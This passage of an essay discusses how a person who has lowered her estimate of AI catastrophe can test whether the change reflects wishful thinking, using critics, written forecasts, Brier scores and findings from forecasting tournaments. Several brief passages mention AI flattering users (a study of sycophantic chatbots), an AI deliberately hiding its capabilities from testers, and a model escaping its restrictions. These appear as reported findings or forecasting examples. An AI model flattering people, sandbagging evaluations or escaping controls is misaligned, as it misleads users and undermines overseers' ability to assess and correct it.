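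For conspiracy theories, there is usually plenty of solid evidence on one side. The evidence about AI catastrophe is much less clear, and a persuasive chatbot might be able to argue Ana up to 30% or down to 3%. If it changed her mind, that would not show that her previous opinion was motivated. The companies that build chatbots also have a stake in what people think of AI risk, so she has reason to be somewhat cautious about what a chatbot tells her.

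Flattery is a more immediate problem. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, had more than 3,000 people discuss political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence and other good qualities. A disagreeable chatbot made their views less extreme and less certain. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but saw the disagreeable one as highly biased.

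If Ana tells a chatbot that she used to be terrified but has calmed down, and asks whether 10% is reasonable, she reveals which answer she would like. McKenna points out that people can easily ask a chatbot for arguments on their own side, and that those who don't realise they are biased won't think to ask for the other side.

Ana can, however, test a chatbot in a way that she can't test a friend. In one conversation, she can describe her month of reading and say that it took her from 30% to 10%. In a separate conversation, with no memory of the first, she can describe the same reading and say that it took her from 10% to 30%. The same evidence can't justify both revisions, so if the chatbot calls both reasonable, she should give its approval no weight.

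### What to show a critic and what to hold back

Ana had to imagine a different result, but she can hide the real one from a critic who has never seen the paper. She can also hide her two estimates, her bad nights and which answer would be a relief. A critic who doesn't know these things has to judge the reasoning.

| What Ana shows the critic | What she holds back | What she asks |
|---|---|---|
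| How the testers tried to make the AI system misbehave | Whether it did | How often would a dangerous system pass these tests? |
| All the essays, and a separate list of her objections | Which essay she made each objection to | Which of the essays does each objection apply to? |
| Everything she read, and what she saved but never opened | Her old and new estimates, and which she would prefer | How much should this reading change somebody's odds, and in which direction? |

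The answer to the last question is a change in the odds because a critic's own estimate, like Ben's, would also depend on the critic's starting view.

Suppose, as before, that Ana's revision came from the one paper. She asks two people, one more worried about AI than she is and one less worried. The more worried critic thinks a dangerous system would pass the tests 60% of the time, and the other thinks it would pass 35% of the time. The first answer would lower an estimate of 30% to about 20%, and the second would lower it to about 13%. Even the less worried critic thinks the paper supports a smaller drop than Ana made. That is a good reason for her to raise her estimate, but her mistake could have come from wishful thinking or from not knowing much about such tests.

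She can learn more about uneven reading from the list of objections. Suppose she complained that two of the alarming essays relied on artificial examples, and the critic says that three of the reassuring ones do too. She now knows that she held the alarming essays to a stricter standard, and the critic could show this without guessing what she wanted.

She should ask for the two or three strongest objections to her reasoning rather than as many as possible. Ballantyne quotes a warning from Norbert Schwarz and colleagues that the harder people try to consider the opposite, the more they often convince themselves that they were right all along. A long list of weak objections might reassure her in the same way.

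If Ana also wants to know whether she seems motivated, she can reveal the rest and ask after the critic has judged the tests, so that the answer can't affect that judgment. Even before then, a critic may guess that anyone asking about AI risk hopes for good news. A friend of a friend is less likely to know what she hopes for, and as far as that person can tell, she might work in AI safety and find a lower number awkward.

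Ana also has to decide in advance what she will do with the answers. Ballantyne points to deans and journal editors, who let somebody else make decisions in which they have an interest. Ana could similarly agree to use the average of her two critics' figures for the tests unless she finds a factual mistake in one of them. If she waits until she has heard the figures, she may decide that the critic whose figure she dislikes is biased. Nobody has tested this whole procedure on people who have changed their minds about AI risk, and it could go wrong if both critics share a mistake.

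## Do written forecasts and scoring records do better?

Ana's agreement with her critics is more likely to hold if she writes it down before she hears their figures. If she had also written down her 30% estimate of catastrophe at the start of the month, she could now look it up instead of trying to remember it. Written forecasts of nearer events would let her check her judgment about AI. After enough of them, she could see whether she tends to err in the direction she finds comforting.

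### What happens to an unwritten estimate

Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of outcomes such as a meeting with Mao or a joint space programme. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their figures, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. This was more common after three to six months (84% of students) than after two weeks (67%). The opposite error, remembering too low a figure for events that hadn't happened, was much weaker.

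Students who had made no forecasts, and only guessed afterwards what they would have said, showed much the same bias. Stating a forecast therefore seems to do little good unless you can look it up later. Fischhoff and Beyth worry about someone who gives an event 30%, sees it happen and remembers having said 50%. He may resolve to prepare better for 50% events, and the next 30% event will surprise him again. The online essay *Hindsight bias* recommends writing predictions down for this reason. It also quotes Fischhoff's later warning that people who forget how much the past surprised them have little reason to change their ideas.

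Nothing has happened yet to settle Ana's question, so her case is closer to an experiment on changed opinions. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) asked students early in a semester whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. They chose 128 who had clear views. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read a one-sided article for or against spanking, gave a current opinion, and then tried to circle the same number they had circled at the start of the semester.

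Students who read an article against their own view moved from 2.23 to 4.02 on average, on a scale where 1 was the most extreme view and 5 meant unsure. They remembered having started at 3.58, so they had forgotten about three-quarters of the change. A second experiment with 117 students found almost the same fraction. How well students remembered the article had no detectable connection with how well they remembered their old opinion.

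Some of this error probably had nothing to do with students changing their minds. Since all the students began with strong views, random memory errors would usually make their old views seem milder. Students who read an article they agreed with also remembered their views as milder than they had reported, though their error was only about a third as large.

If Ana forgot three-quarters of her change, she would remember starting at 15% and think she had moved by only five points, which would give her little reason for suspicion. She may remember better than the students did, because she has told people the 30% figure and lost sleep over it. An old message to a friend could confirm what her estimate was.

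People with a reason to misremember tend to err in the direction that suits them. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers at a chain of food and drink stores who competed every quarter for bonuses. Each manager received a table with everyone's rank and discussed it with a superior. About two months later, the researchers offered managers a small payment for recalling their own rank to within ten places. They found that 56% of the managers remembered a rank better than their real one, and 24% remembered a worse one. Those who had done best remembered accurately.

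The managers also predicted how they would rank next time. Nearly half were more optimistic than a statistical model based on their past results, and about a fifth were more pessimistic. Huffman and colleagues found that managers with flattering memories were more likely to be overconfident, even after accounting for their past performance. Years of experience made no clear difference. The managers were predicting from memory, although the firm had kept perfect records throughout.

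That study couldn't show whether the flattering memories caused the overconfidence. An experiment in Walters and Fernbach's *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* (2021) suggests they contribute to it. Some of the 366 investors looked up the returns on the two investments that had most affected their portfolios in the previous year, while the others looked up only which sectors they had invested in. Those who had seen their returns expected to beat the market by 5.8 percentage points over the next year, compared with 9.2 for the others. Walters and Fernbach accept that looking up the returns may also have made some people less willing to boast.

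Ana's record would be more useful if, besides her 30%, it included how far she trusted the tests before she opened the reassuring paper. She could then ask why a pass took her to 10% and not 18%. There might be an innocent answer, such as that the tests, as described, looked better than she had expected. But she would have to say what in the description convinced her, and a critic could examine it.

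### The price of saying 40%

To learn from written forecasts, Ana needs a way to grade them. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Ana gives an event a 40% chance, she scores 0.6 squared, or 0.36, if it happens and 0.4 squared, or 0.16, if it doesn't.

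Suppose the right probability is 70%. Ana's 40% forecast will score 70% of 0.36 plus 30% of 0.16 on average, which is 0.30. A forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21. Ana's score is 0.09 worse per question, which is the square of the gap between 70% and 40%. Any forecast other than 70% would also score worse on average, so she can expect her best score by writing down what she thinks. The penalty is the same whether she said 40% because she wanted it to be true or because she knew too little.

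Ana can't see that penalty in a handful of questions, because her worse forecast still scores better than the 70% forecast whenever the event fails to happen, which is 30% of the time. An average's standard error measures how far it is likely to stray through luck, and statisticians usually want a gap of about twice that before they rule luck out. The table shows how many independent questions this takes.

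| Right probability | Ana's forecast | Average loss per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 0.09 | about 37 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.01 | about 340 |
| 18% | 10% | 0.006 | about 370 |

The last row uses the numbers from Ana's case. If 18% were right, it would take about 370 separate worlds, each with its own chance of an AI catastrophe, to show convincingly that 10% was too low. It also matters whether the questions are independent. Ten questions about the next AI model's scores on ten similar tests are closer to one question than to ten, because a surprisingly good model will do well on most of them.

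Ana also doesn't know the right probabilities, so she has to compare her scores with somebody else's. Until recently, good forecasts on questions she chose were expensive. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Ana could write down her own forecast before asking one of these systems for its figure, so that she doesn't copy it.

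### Keeping score, and explaining it away

The best evidence that people can improve with this kind of practice comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Their team won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast events, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a certain date, and graded the forecasts with Brier scores.

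The researchers gave some volunteers, chosen at random, less than an hour of training in habits such as starting from how often similar things have happened before. Trained forecasters were roughly 10% more accurate than untrained ones. Working in a team also helped. Each year, the researchers put the top 2% or so into teams together, and these people, the original superforecasters, mostly kept their lead. If they had got there by luck, most should have slipped back towards the average.

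The project scored everyone, so it can't show how much scoring alone contributed. Its questions also had clear answers within months, which gave forecasters the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good judgment. Still, the volunteers improved without anyone diagnosing their motives. Someone who learns to start from past frequencies leaves less room for her wishes to affect the answer, whether or not she notices them.

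Scoring forecasts helps only people who accept their scores. In his earlier study of political experts, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock went back to people whose forecasts had failed and asked them to explain why. Many thought they had been almost right. An expert who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point to the coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded. One who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could mention the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. Others said only the timing was off and the event would still happen, or that something nobody could have foreseen had prevented it.

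These excuses may be true, and the Quebec vote was close. But experts whose forecasts came true rarely said they had almost been wrong, though some must have been. Tetlock had also asked some experts beforehand how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the world was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. From their answers, he could work out how much each result should change their minds. Experts who turned out to be wrong changed their minds less than their earlier answers required.

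Ana could borrow both ideas. If she excuses a failed forecast as a near miss, she should also go through her successful ones and mark those that nearly failed. She can also write down beforehand what each answer would mean for her catastrophe estimate. Suppose she forecasts whether, by the end of 2027, outside testers will catch a leading AI system deliberately hiding what it can do. She gives this a 60% chance if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 30% chance if it isn't. A yes should then double her odds, raising her estimate from 10% to 18%, and a no should lower it to 6%. If the answer is yes and she still wants to stay at 10%, she will at least have to explain why she no longer accepts the numbers she wrote down.

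### No score for the end of the world

None of this gives Ana a score for the catastrophe estimate itself. She would have to wait decades for one, and she would almost certainly be reading it in a world where the catastrophe hadn't happened. In that world, the lower, more comfortable estimate always gets the better Brier score, whatever the right number was, so 10% scores better than 30%, and 1% scores better than either.

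Forecasters therefore have to find people who do well on nearer questions and ask them about the distant ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a tournament, partly to see whether this works, in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast short- and long-term threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

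By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
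| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. That result matters for anyone who distrusts the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups were much more accurate than members of the public, but no more accurate than a simple rule predicting no change. Taking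 the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal.

In the comparison that matters most for Ana, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, from AI or anything else. The worried forecasters had been about as accurate as the calm ones, so neither group can yet use its record to support its catastrophe estimate.

That may partly be because 38 questions are too few. By the calculation above, 38 independent questions are about enough to detect someone who says 40% when the right answer is 70%, but several of these were about the same fast-moving technology. If much of each person's score is luck, the scores will correlate weakly with everything, including any real skill at judging catastrophe. The lack of a correlation is therefore weak evidence that no real relationship exists. The next batch of questions resolves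 in 2030.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, more recently compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and also found nearly all of them too slow. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred. If Ana became calmer partly because she expected AI to advance slowly, she has good reason to re-examine that part of her reasoning. But she could be wrong about the speed of AI and still be right that people will keep control of what they build.

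The low correlation also limits what AI forecasters can do for her. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the chances of catastrophe. The models approach superforecasters' accuracy on ordinary questions, but that kind of accuracy gave no indication of who was right in the 2022 tournament. Alexander says researchers still need to find out how well the models' success carries over to less traditional questions.

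### Guessing what other careful people will say

In 2021, Ezra Karger, Tetlock and two co-authors proposed a way to score forecasts without knowing the answer. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn points for predicting the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, who are trying to predict theirs. The two groups can't communicate. The best way to predict what the other group will say is often to work out the answer carefully yourself, since they will be doing the same. When the researchers tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked, it produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used it for questions that wouldn't resolve for decades.

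The weakness of this method is that it rewards agreement. If the other group's median is 2% and Ana has good private reasons for 10%, she will score better by writing 2%. When all the skilled forecasters make the same mistake, the people who also make it get the best scores, so the scores would not reveal a wish for comfort that affected everybody. The method works well against carelessness but badly against shared blind spots, and both may be common in forecasts on Ana's question.

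Ana can still use it for the smaller task of checking her beliefs about what experts think. A person who has calmed down may come to believe that the experts have calmed down too. Ana could write down what she thinks a panel of experts would say before looking up their answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts give a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. If her guesses are far too low or far too high, she learns that she has misjudged the experts' opinions, but not whether the experts are right.

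### Promising to look again

A record is also a good place to promise to reconsider. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post by Valentine on the forum LessWrong, suggests that some people's fear of AI comes more from their own emotional state than from the world. It proposes that if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, people who focus on doom should stop and seriously reconsider.

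The date is the best part of this idea. Someone who has agreed to review her fear in 2028 can't put it off forever by saying that the disaster is late, as some of Tetlock's experts did. The condition is weaker, because people have to judge by feel whether the situation is "much as it was". A frightened reader in 2028 will probably see more important changes than a calm one. According to Todd, AI has moved faster since early 2025 than nearly everyone predicted, but two readers could easily disagree about whether the danger has changed.

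The post's advice to reconsider is also only for worried people. Ana has already calmed down, so she needs a scheduled review that could make her more worried again. She might write that she will review her 10% on 1 June 2028, list the four or five events she will check, and note what her estimate would become if each one happened. She could take some of her questions from the public survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, in which people forecast the coming year in AI. Somebody else's list is harder to tilt towards reassuring questions.

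### A log of good and bad news

Ana could also use her record to look for bias towards comfort. Whenever she changes a forecast about AI that can be checked within a year or two, she would write down the old figure, the new figure, and whether the change came as a relief or a worry. She has to record the feeling that same day, because once she knows the answer, she may decide that a change that turned out to be wrong never felt like a relief.

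To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she asks only whether unsettling events will happen, such as a serious accident or a model escaping its restrictions. Once enough questions have answers, she sorts them into two groups by whether her last change to the forecast was comforting or alarming. She then checks whether the events in each group happened more or less often than she had forecast.

| What Ana tends to do | After comforting changes, unsettling events happen | After alarming changes, unsettling events happen |
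|---|---|---|
| Leans towards comfort | More often than she said | More often than she said |
| Leans towards alarm | Less often than she said | Less often than she said |
| Overreacts to all news | More often than she said | Less often than she said |
| Reacts too little to all news | Less often than she said | More often than she said |

Ana's log needs both comforting and alarming revisions. If she recorded only the comforting ones and found that they went too far, she might blame a wish for comfort when she actually overreacts to whatever she read last. If the alarming ones also went too far, overreaction would be the likelier explanation. She should also score the forecasts she replaced, to see whether each change improved her Brier score. If her comforting changes usually made it worse and her alarming ones usually made it better, she would have forecast better by making only the alarming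 changes.

She will need a long record to detect a bias. Suppose that after comforting changes of mind she gives unsettling events a 20% chance, and they happen 30% of the time. She would need about 84 such questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error. At one comforting change a week, that would take more than a year and a half, plus the wait for the answers. Most people won't keep this up, and someone who is sleeping well again may not much want to.

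Forecasts in the log that lean towards comfort could still have a cause other than wishful thinking. If we assume that slow progress is the comforting answer, the superforecasters of 2022 leaned that way on AI, but they may just have expected technology to move at its usual pace. Todd's figures were too slow as well, and he can hardly have been comforting himself, because he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Ana could test for this by adding questions on which fast progress would be good news, such as whether AI will help to find a new treatment for some disease. If her forecasts are too low on those as well, she probably misjudges the speed of AI in general. Wishful thinking becomes a better explanation if they are too low only for events that would frighten her.

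With enough entries, Ana could use the log to base her correction on her own behaviour instead of making one up. Going from 20% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 1.7. If that has been her usual error after comforting changes, she could apply it to her catastrophe estimate and move from 10% to about 16%. This assumes that she errs as much about extinction as she does about next year's accidents. The evidence about extinction is much less clear, and in experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, people showed more wishful thinking when the evidence was less clear, so her usual correction might be too small. It might also be too large, if she is more careful with the question she cares about most.

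However long Ana keeps the log, she can't use it to identify which revisions a wish affected. An average error of ten points could come from a wish that lowered every comforting forecast a little, or from one that distorted a third of them badly and didn't affect the rest. Individual outcomes don't help either. Something with a fair 20% chance happens one time in five, so if it happens, Ana can't conclude that her 20% was wishful, and if it doesn't, the forecast may still have been wishful. Her move from 30% to 10% would be one entry in the log, with no known answer to score it against.
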